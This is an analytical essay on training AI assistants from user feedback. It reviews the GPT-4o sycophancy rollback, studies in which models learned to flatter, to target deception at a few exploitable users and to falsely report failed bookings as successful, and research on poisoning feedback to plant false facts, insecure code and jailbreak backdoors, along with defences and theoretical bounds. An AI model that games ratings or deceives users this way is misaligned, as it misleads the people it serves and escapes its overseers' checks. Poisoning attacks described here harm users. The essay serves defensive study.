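In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

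OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" and it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers, "likely amplifying" the shift.

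OpenAI does not blame thumbs-up ratings alone, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without them. People often cite the episode as proof that training on these ratings causes sycophancy, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

The failure of the tests is better documented. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and the users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on that result and later called this the wrong decision.

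An A/B test based on ratings is a weak check on a model trained on ratings. If people reward flattery when they supply the training data, they will probably reward it again in the test. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard, even though they could not say exactly what bothered them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. These statements don't establish how much the added ratings contributed.

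### More hearts, more goodbyes

An experiment at Meta comes closer to isolating the effect of user reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight on a reward model for heart reactions. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
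|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still typing. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, compared with about 2,100 extra goodbyes.

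The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, but even after it did, the reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase. However, the connection between a heart and a good answer had weakened, and the correlation never measured that connection. A company can therefore predict its correctors' reactions very well and still know little about how often those reactions are wrong.

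### Harmful answers for 2% of users

The hearts experiment changed the chatbot's manner with everyone, which made the problem fairly easy to spot. A model could also learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in simulation before the GPT-4o episode.

They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

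- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence. The model learned to give it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

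At first, every simulated user could be won over by bad answers. The researchers then reduced the share of such users in therapy conversations to as little as 2%. Even then, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that 2% while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

The assistant could tell exploitable users from the others because each conversation came with some background on the user. This background hinted that the exploitable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. A further test showed that the hint did not have to be about gullibility. Any detail that correlates with how someone rates answers could work, and a real assistant that remembers past conversations has many such details.

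Even a small group of mistaken users can be enough to teach a model to treat them differently. If 2% of users rate harmful advice +1 and good advice −1, and everybody else does the reverse, giving everyone good advice earns 0.96 on average, while giving everyone harmful advice earns −0.96. Giving each group the advice it rates highly earns 1. This is only 0.04 more than good advice for everyone earns, but training can produce this behavior if the model can distinguish the groups. Estimating a single reliability for all users would hide the problem, because their ratings are right 98% of the time on average.

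Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in publicly available safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

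Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change as well. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A random audit of real conversations would be more likely to reveal the change. At that rate, a sample of 300 conversations would include about six with exploitable users, with a 0.2% chance of including none. The auditor would still have to recognize the harm, which is easy if the assistant recommends drugs and much harder if it leaves out a risk.

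The study is two years old, and its largest model had only 27 billion parameters. A current model would probably be a better judge than GPT-4o-mini, but the assistants it checked would also be more capable. The study's larger weakness is that its ratings were simulated. The researchers also chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the setting about trying something harmful unrealistic. Later work supports the general incentive better than the targeting. In Kongsilp's 2026 study, simulated customers also thanked an assistant for bookings that they couldn't see had failed, and Shapira and colleagues found reward models that favor agreement with false beliefs. Neither study tested whether a model would single out a small group.

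### When real users expose the problem

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming the reward more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users trying to get something done are "less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat becomes "a bug report". Cursor has seen such attempts and changed its training in response. The argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state, that the reward captures what users want.

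Programming is a favorable case for this because people can run the code, and Cursor usually gets their reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. The GPT-4o episode also supports the argument up to a point, since two days of general use revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. But the users in the A/B test had seen the same model and liked it. Perhaps people enjoy one flattering answer but tire of them within a week, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

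Other harms stay hidden for longer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed a moral judgment or personal decision over to the model. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Thumbs-up ratings were much less common than average when users seemed to regret acting on Claude's words or moral judgments, for example when they sent a message it had drafted and then felt that it wasn't really them.

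We would expect this pattern if people punished only the harms they notice, but it does not prove that they do, because the definition of the low-rated group often included expressions of regret. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Still, the ratings came from real users and would have rewarded some of the conversations that misled them.

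The argument for live users therefore holds when they can see the harm and it appears quickly. A broken program usually meets both conditions. A false flight confirmation may become obvious only at the airport, after a system that retrains weekly has done so several times. A user who never questions a false belief may not complain at all. Jackson and colleagues expect coding assistants to take on longer tasks and to receive feedback every few hours or less. They think this feedback will be clearer because people will judge a finished result, but a fault will also have longer to spread before anyone reacts.

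### Measuring correctors on the current model

Training changes the mix of errors the assistant makes, so a measured catch rate can go out of date even if the correctors are as careful as before.

Suppose that the 200 wrong drafts on the example desk's first day consist of 100 obvious errors, of which operators catch 90%, and 100 convincing ones, of which they catch 50%. Together these give the familiar catch rate of 70%. The table compares two ways that training might change the errors:

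| | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Catch rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100 | 100 | 70% | 60 |
| Training removes errors that operators catch | 10 | 80 | 54% | 41 |
| Training also rewards convincing errors | 10 | 160 | 52% | 81 |

In the last row, operators fix 89 drafts. A company that still assumed a 70% catch rate would calculate that 89 / 0.7 = 127 drafts had been wrong and that operators had missed 38 of them. It would report that missed errors had fallen by over a third since the first day, from 60 to 38, although they had actually risen to 81. If it adjusted its training with the old rate, it would reinforce the convincing errors further.

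The catch rate can't distinguish the last two rows, since 54% and 52% are nearly the same. The company also needs the number of missed errors, which it can estimate by auditing a random sample of accepted drafts from the current version. If the assistant writes several candidates and sends the best, the sample has to come from the ones it sends. Checking some extra drafts with unusually high predicted ratings would also make sense, because overrated answers are more common among them, but the estimate should exclude these extra drafts.

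This audit is needed even when the feedback is recent. Jackson and colleagues train on reactions to the current model partly because older data make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. Recent reactions keep the record of what users like up to date, but if a new kind of error fools users, the newest ratings will be wrong about it.

Frequent retraining makes it harder to audit every version. Auditing 300 drafts takes 25 hours, so a desk that retrains weekly could audit each version. A system that retrains every five hours produces about 34 versions a week, and auditing all of them would take about 840 hours. Its operator could pool small samples from consecutive versions, but the pooled estimate would lag behind any sudden change. Otherwise, the operator has to retrain less often or limit how much the model can change between audits.

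## How much can a malicious corrector change?

An attacker can pick one subject and give only false feedback about it, whereas sincere correctors make mistakes on whatever they happen to be working on. In experiments on small models, such an attack has worked with as few as nine false corrections among 85,000 honest ones, though not reliably.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker's power depends largely on which parts of a feedback event the attacker can choose.

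| Control over | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | Users who rate answers, hired labelers who rank prepared ones | Rewarding bad answers that happen to appear |
| Prompts and ratings | Ordinary chatbot users, labelers who write their own requests | Choosing the subject, then rewarding false answers about it |
| The corrected text | Operators who edit drafts, programmers whose edited code becomes training data | Writing the false answer directly |
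| Many accounts | Anyone who can create, buy or steal them | Multiplying any of the above and making it look like agreement |

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a hired annotator deliberately ranks harmful answers above safe ones. An operator who edits drafts has much more direct control, because imitation training teaches the assistant to copy the edited text.

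Operators are also few. If the example support desk's 20 operators do equal amounts of work, each supplies 5% of the corrections, more than any single user of a popular chatbot could. But their employer knows who they are, and each false correction also goes to a customer, who may complain.

### False facts from an ordinary user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM, first posted July 2025) tested what a simulated attacker could do as a user with only prompts and ratings, unable to edit the model's replies or the training data. The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and cross-checked their results on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 2,000 examples, 10% from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. The training method, KTO, learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

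For comparison, they also gave an attacker privileged access, which meant putting false examples straight into the training data. The resulting model chose the false statement in 97% of two-option questions and gave it in 93% of its answers to open questions. The ordinary user had less success:

| What the attacker taught | Two-option questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | Rose from 5% to 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | No effect |
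| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 81% | No effect |
| An insecure coding habit | Rose to 53% | 60% |

A model that guesses on two-option questions scores 50%, so at 51% the model had probably gone from rejecting the false claim to being undecided. The 65% and 81% are clearer successes. The insecure code is probably the most worrying result, because it appeared when the model wrote a program, as it would for a real user. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing its knowledge. They needed 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 to get the invented animal into even 16% of open answers.

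The attack was also weaker with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. The false claim appeared in 11% of two-option answers and 5% of open ones. The paper calls these effects comparable to those under KTO, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's rates of 51% and 65%.

The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% afterwards, and it stayed at around 60% in the ordinary user's attack. The poisoned models would have passed a pre-release check that tested only general ability.

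### Why honest feedback may not drown out an attacker

Thousands of honest users can outvote one attacker only if they give feedback on the same subject as the attacker.

Suppose a support assistant receives 100,000 honest feedback events, none about gift card refunds, and an attacker adds 100 false events that are all about gift card refunds. The attacker has supplied about 0.1% of the data but all of the feedback on that topic. Another 900,000 honest events about other topics would cut the attacker's share to about 0.01% but would not contradict any of the false events. But 500 honest events about gift card refunds would outnumber the false ones five to one.

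Hillel and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. The attacker's examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes it in unrelated directions. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a very large collection of text. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and tried to make them produce gibberish whenever a secret phrase appeared. This is a backdoor, a behavior that stays hidden until something specific triggers it. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest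 models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text.

A secret phrase is an extreme case of an uncontested subject, because no honest document contains it. So the result doesn't show that 250 false corrections could teach a model that refunds take ten days when thousands of honest corrections support five.

### Does the pretraining result apply to feedback?

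This finding seems to apply fairly well when the assistant is trained to imitate corrected text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests that included a secret phrase. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

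Training through a reward model may be harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a hired annotator who tried to plant a secret word that would switch off a model's safety training. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the word was present. But the attacker had to poison about 5% (roughly 2,100) for the word to work on the assistant itself. In the last stage of training, the assistant writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker no longer chooses which answers to reward. A smaller share was enough when the attack covered one narrow subject or training ran longer.

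That experiment varied the poisoned share of a single dataset, so it can't show whether the attacker needed a 5% share or 2,100 examples, whatever the dataset's size. One operator on a desk of 20 could supply 5% of its corrections, but at nine a day would need about 233 working days to supply 2,100. For a chatbot with millions of ratings, 2,100 would be easier to supply than 5%.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* reports that PoisonBench, a set of tests for preference training, also measured poison as a share of the data. The effect grew with the logarithm of that share, so each doubling of the share increased the effect by about the same amount. The case for measuring poison by the number of examples instead of their share is therefore good for imitation, plausible for training directly on ratings, and untested for reward models.

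### When the attacker writes the correction

Honest feedback can also gradually overwrite what an attacker has taught. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FDI*, using a code-completion system they built with a 350-million-parameter model. The system retrained on programmers' corrected code, and the attacker controlled both the unfinished code and the correction. The attacker's three backdoors made the model suggest an outdated, insecure encryption setting, show an advertisement, or install a malicious package.

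The model learned from five batches of code in turn. When 9 of the 85,082 examples in the last batch were poisoned, the attacker's suggestion appeared in 21% to 69% of the cases meant to trigger it. In a second experiment, the poison was in the first batch and the later ones were clean:

| Poisoned share of first batch | Success right after | After one clean batch | After four clean batches |
|---|---|---|---|
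| 0.01% | 22–79% | 0–32% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 91–99% | 41–78% | 0–3% |
| 1% | Nearly 100% | 98–99% | 31–96% |

The smallest attacks soon lost their effect, but two of the three largest remained almost fully effective after four clean batches. When the attacker poisoned the fifth batch too, the attacks mostly regained about their original effectiveness. Frequent retraining might therefore remove the effect of a single attack sooner, but it would also let a persistent attacker check the results and try again sooner.

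Sun and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 10 accounts in a system with 100,000 users, if every account supplied the same amount of feedback. This assumes that the effect depends on the share of feedback that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, nine might be enough regardless of the number of users, and one busy account could supply them.

Another attack targeted a system that stored users' corrections as examples for later requests, without changing any weights. The system's quality filters accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections. But only 0.6% to 8.8% of later test requests produced the result the attacker wanted, partly because the system often retrieved other examples.

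### Attempts on live systems

The best records of real attacks on feedback come from email, where a "not spam" report can help a spammer's next message get through. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. Bursztein describes such attempts as regular but doesn't report how far any of them shifted the filter.

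In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues examined four months of votes at a large web mail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over and were using to vote "not spam". Laboratory work suggests that poisoned training data can seriously damage spam filters. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a filter called SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

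The evidence from chatbots is more ambiguous. In August 2022, Meta opened a chatbot to adults in the United States, partly to study how a model could keep improving through conversations with the public. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) warned that this would require learning methods that could withstand adversarial behavior. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 227,637 of the conversations and classed 26% as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

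Abusive users did not necessarily give false feedback. Paid workers judged 92% of the chatbot messages that users had liked to be good in ordinary conversations, and 81% in adversarial ones. For unrated messages, the shares were 85% and 77%. Liked messages were therefore still good more often than unrated ones in adversarial conversations, though by 4 percentage points instead of 7. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback may have been genuine. An attacker who chatted politely but gave false feedback would not stand out in these figures.

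### Looking for odd examples or odd people

The simplest defence is to remove examples that look unusual. Sun and colleagues tried three published detectors on feedback in which 1% of the examples were poisoned, the easiest level they had to offer. One grouped examples by how the model represented them internally, another looked for outliers among those representations, and the third looked for words that didn't fit their context. The results for the insecure encryption setting were:

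| Detector | Poison flagged | Honest data flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 44% | 45% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| ONION | 52% | 46% |

All three did about as well as picking examples at random. A false correction can be well-formed code or text, so it may have no odd features to find.

Judging people by all of their feedback works better, at least against crude attackers. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues trained a model to recognize unsafe messages from about 200 labelled examples, half of them from simulated trolls. One group of trolls reversed most of their labels, while the other supplied only subtle unsafe messages and always labelled them safe. The filters trained models on part of the data and checked whether their predictions matched the labels in the rest. The figures below are the final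 model's error rates.

| Filter | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who call subtle unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data perfectly | 8% | 5% |

Against the second group, both filters made the model worse than having no filter. The researchers think this is partly because nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of those subtle messages for comparison. The gift-card attacker would have the same advantage. Half of the users in this test were trolls, so the error rates are a poor guide to a service where attackers are rare, but the same failure could happen there.

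Xu and colleagues report that filtering suspicious users out of the real BlenderBot feedback raised a reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. The filter removes anyone who disagrees with the model too often, so we can't tell from the small gain how many of those users were malicious. Training on paid workers' judgments gave 88.8% accuracy with about a quarter as many labels, but paid workers also labelled the test data, which probably favored the model trained on their judgments.

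A company can detect attackers who use many accounts by looking for accounts that vote alike. Agreement is normally reassuring, but it is suspicious when thousands of accounts cast the same votes on the same spam. Ramachandran and colleagues found the 1.1 million accounts by clustering them this way, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Existing clustering methods, built to find accounts that send spam, were only about a tenth as effective. A 0.17% rate would still mean wrongly flagging 1,700 of every million honest accounts, so a company might ignore a flagged account's feedback rather than close the account. Clustering also can't catch an attacker who uses only one account, because there is no group of similar accounts to find.

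Any detector that learns from data needs retraining too, which gives attackers another target. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of how to detect malicious crowd workers, warns that these workers can change their behavior or pollute the detector's training data.

### Earning trust and then spending it

A reputation system gives more weight to people who have been right before. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, designed one for email and worked out how long an attacker would need to get past it. Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1. On a day when a user is among the first to report a message that trusted users also call spam, the score rises:

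new trust = old trust + α × (1 − old trust).

If the user calls a message legitimate after the trusted users have identified it as spam, the score falls:

new trust = old trust − β × old trust.

When α is small and β is large, users gain trust slowly and lose it quickly. A new user who earns the reward every day has a score of 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n days. If α is 0.1 and the threshold for trust is 0.8, the user needs 16 days to pass it. If β is 0.5, one false report then halves the score, and the user needs another 11 days of rewards to pass the threshold again.

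The attacker also needs enough trusted accounts to decide the outcome. If the filter acts when its reporters' trust scores total 40, then 50 accounts with scores of 0.8 are enough. In simulations, Zheleva and colleagues found that the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker held most of the provider's accounts. But they warn that malicious users could gain trust "only to abuse it later", since a spammer loses very little by honestly reporting other people's spam.

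The penalty applies only if someone contradicts the lie. This often happens with spam, because the same message goes to thousands of people. With an assistant, usually only one person corrects each event, so a false correction about an obscure rule may never conflict with anyone else's.

A reliability score can make the attack stronger. Suppose an operator makes 950 good corrections and 50 false ones, all about gift cards. The operator's overall flip rate is 5%, so weighting corrections by 1 − 2ε gives each of them a weight of 0.9. An honest but careless colleague with a flip rate of 20% gets 0.6. Because of the 950 good corrections, the attacker's false ones count one and a half times as much as the colleague's corrections. Gold questions would reveal the problem only if some were about gift cards. It would be safer to require a second person to confirm any correction that changes a fact,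 however reliable its author has been, or to cap how much any one account can contribute.

Provenance, a record of where each feedback event came from, is mainly useful after an attacker is discovered, when the company can find everything the attacker supplied and retrain without it. It can't identify a lie either. Sun and colleagues suggest collecting a clean set of feedback from verified users and using it to spot suspicious feedback from others. They didn't test this, and they note that attackers could buy or borrow trusted accounts.

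Bursztein recommends comparing each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic and testing it on a fixed set of attacks and normal messages before release. These checks have the advantage of working without knowing who the attacker is, but Bursztein gives no figures for how many attacks they catch. A fixed test of an assistant would miss the gift-card attack unless it included a question about gift cards.

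### The gap between experiments and production

None of these experiments poisoned a current production assistant through its own feedback buttons. Hillel et al. and Sun et al. trained small open models on simulated feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a commercial model, but it is now very old, and the researchers uploaded the poisoned training data themselves rather than getting it past a company's filters.

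The closest test of a more recent model covers only the first step of the attack. Hillel and colleagues found that GPT-5 would write the attacker's false statements in 43% of attempts, so an attacker would have had something to reward. They couldn't train GPT-5 on those ratings, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They also measured their own models' behavior right after training, so it is unclear whether the false claims would survive several more rounds of honest feedback.

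Email providers have recorded real attackers using real accounts to attack spam filters on a very large scale, but the published reports don't show how much the attacks changed the trained filter.

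## Can the damage from bad feedback be bounded in advance?

An experiment shows what one attack did to one model, whereas a guarantee would have to cover every attack up to a given size, including untried ones. Researchers have proved such guarantees, but for a learner much simpler than a language model.

### A learner that only sees comparisons

The learner is called a dueling bandit. In each round, it shows two options for a request, and a person picks one. Its score is its regret, the total quality it has lost compared with always showing the best option. Regret suits live feedback because it includes the mistakes made while learning, and real customers receive those answers.

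Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, add an attacker who sees both options and the person's honest choice, then decides whether to flip it. The attacker can flip at most C choices in T rounds. Each option's quality is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to find the weights. The chance of picking an option rises with its lead in quality, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the slope of that curve is never below some number m. With high probability, the regret of their method is at most of the order of

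(d√T + dC) / m,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The d√T term is the cost of learning from honest but noisy choices, and the dC term is the cost of the flips.

The bound is much smaller over many rounds because its two terms are added instead of multiplied. Some earlier methods for learners that receive a numerical reward had a second term of dC√T, where this bound has dC. With a million rounds (T) and 100 flips (C), dC√T is 100,000d and dC is 100d.

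### Trusting unfamiliar comparisons less

The improvement comes from a weighting rule in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), which Di and colleagues adapted to comparisons:

weight = min(1, threshold / uncertainty), with a threshold of about √d / C.

Uncertainty is high when past comparisons say little about the present one. In the simplest case, where each comparison concerns a single topic, it is roughly 1/√(1 + S), where S is the total weight of earlier comparisons on that topic. With d = 16 and C = 40, the threshold is 4/40 = 0.1:

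| Earlier weight on the topic (S) | Uncertainty | Weight of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 1 |

One flip can shift the learner's estimate by at most weight × uncertainty, which never exceeds 0.1. Forty flips can therefore shift it by at most 4, which equals √d and is about the size of the error that ordinary noise causes. Without the weights, a flip on a new topic could shift the estimate ten times as much.

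The rule doesn't detect lies, so honest choices on a new topic also start with a weight of 0.1. This makes the learner slow to learn anything new, and the dC term accounts for that slowness. If an attacker kept lying about gift cards and nobody contradicted the lies, the lies would reach full weight after about 180 choices. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack, because it holds only for up to 40 flips.

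### Why some damage is unavoidable

Di and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid damage proportional to dC. Suppose a learner has ten standard replies, one better than the other nine, and C is 100. The attacker knows which reply is best and replaces the person's choice with a coin toss the first 100 times that reply appears.

Each comparison shows two replies, so after 250 comparisons at most five of the ten replies can have appeared 100 times. The learner can't tell the others apart, and if the best reply is among them, it has been losing quality the whole time. Doubling either the number of candidate replies or the number of flips doubles how long this lasts.

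### A constant share of bad labels

With T = 1,000,000, √T is 1,000, so the two terms are equal when C is 1,000, or 0.1% of the labels. The next table assumes that 1% of labels are bad however long the system runs. It compares the sizes of the terms but doesn't predict actual losses, because the formula leaves out constants.

| Rounds (T) | Bad labels (C) | √T | Average loss per round | Share of bad labels at which the terms are equal |
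|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.020d | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.011d | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0101d | 0.01% |

More data nearly eliminates the loss due to learning, but the average loss never falls below 0.01d, so the total loss keeps growing for as long as the system runs. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result for linear models that learn from stored data, where the best possible guarantees worsen in proportion to the share of the data that is corrupted.

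However, C doesn't have to include every mistake. The preference formula already allows for mistakes on close calls. It can also account for random flips at a known rate ε, because these only flatten the curve, multiplying its slope by 1 − 2ε. The number of comparisons needed to reach the same average loss then grows by the same factor as it does when the training loss is corrected for random flips.

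Only errors with a pattern count towards C, such as those caused by an attack or by a refund rule that everybody misremembers. If that rule decides 1% of comparisons, the table applies to the desk even though nobody is acting in bad faith.

### Guessing the number of flips

The weighting rule uses C to set its threshold, but a company doesn't know how many of its labels are bad, so it has to choose an allowance instead. Di and colleagues show that if the true number stays within the allowance, regret is at most on the order of d√T + d × allowance, with m fixed. If the true number is higher, their only guarantee is that regret grows no faster than T, which is true of any learner.

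A company that sets a larger allowance accepts a weaker bound, even if nobody cheats. Over a million rounds, an allowance of 1,000 gives a bound of 2,000d, while an allowance of 10,000 gives 11,000d.

He and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this choice. If a learner is close to the best possible on clean data, about √T flips are enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. Such a learner rarely tries options that look bad, so an attacker can keep a good option looking bad forever by flipping the feedback from those few trials. A learner that tries such options more often does worse on clean data, but misleading it takes more flips.

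The result is less severe if the attacker must commit before seeing which option the learner chose. Methods for learning from numerical rewards can then cope with an unknown C, according to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026). But anyone who corrects a draft has already seen it, so the more severe result is the relevant one for live feedback.

Asking for feedback on the same draft again would help if the company could do it. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the learner gets only one label for each attempt, so it can't remove a bad label by repeating the question. A support desk also usually gets one reaction per draft, although it can pay for second reviews. The paper also gives the learner an upper limit on the number of flipped labels.

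### Do people's errors shrink with experience?

Treating ordinary people as attackers may be too pessimistic. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, assume instead that people misjudge quality at first and improve. In round t, a person's error can shift the apparent quality gap between two options by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ means faster improvement. They prove that the best achievable regret is of the order of

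d × max(√T, T^ρ).

| ρ | Error after 10,000 rounds, compared with the start | T^ρ after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 10% | About 32,000 |
| 1 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Improvement helps, since the average loss falls towards zero whenever ρ is below 1, but only by reducing the total amount of error. Cheng and colleagues found that a learner can't also exploit the knowledge that errors shrink, though they had hoped it could. Their lower bound has the same order as earlier ones for arbitrary corruption of the same total size. They call this a hint because errors in their setting distort a person's sense of quality, whereas errors in the earlier settings flip the recorded choice.

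Human error does no more damage than ordinary learning only if ρ is 0.5 or less, so errors must at least halve every time experience quadruples. Operators seem unlikely to improve this fast for long. Cheng and colleagues base their assumption on behavioral studies in which people refine their preferences as they use a system. Such improvement is plausible for someone discovering what music they like, but less so for an operator who never finds out about missed errors and so has little to learn from.

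Studies give little evidence that people who check things repeatedly get steadily better at it. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers over their whole time on several tasks and found that they got faster while their accuracy stayed about the same, with an average drop of 1.5% that could be chance. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people picked which of two texts seemed human, and they got neither better nor worse during a session.

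People who review code written by AI agents may become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of such code by 400 repeat reviewers. Between their least and most experienced periods, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over that time. The size of the AI-written changes stayed flat, but size is a crude measure of difficulty. The study also doesn't establish how many of the extra approvals were mistakes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behavior, but no decline in the language of their reviews.

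The desk may not improve even if each operator does. The t in the formula counts rounds since the system started, but a new operator starts with no experience. With steady staff turnover, average experience and average error both level off, which brings back the constant share of bad labels. Retraining can have the same effect by replacing errors that operators have learned to spot with unfamiliar ones.

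### Capping what one account can contribute

A company can limit how much each malicious corrector adds to C by capping the number of examples it accepts per account. If the cap is five, malicious feedback adds at most five times the number of malicious accounts to C. The company still has to estimate how many accounts are malicious, but that may be easier than estimating the number of flips.

Suppose a company trains on 100,000 examples with this cap, and an attacker controls 50 accounts. The attacker can then supply 250 examples. That is only 0.25% of the data, but some of the poisoning experiments succeeded with 250 or fewer.

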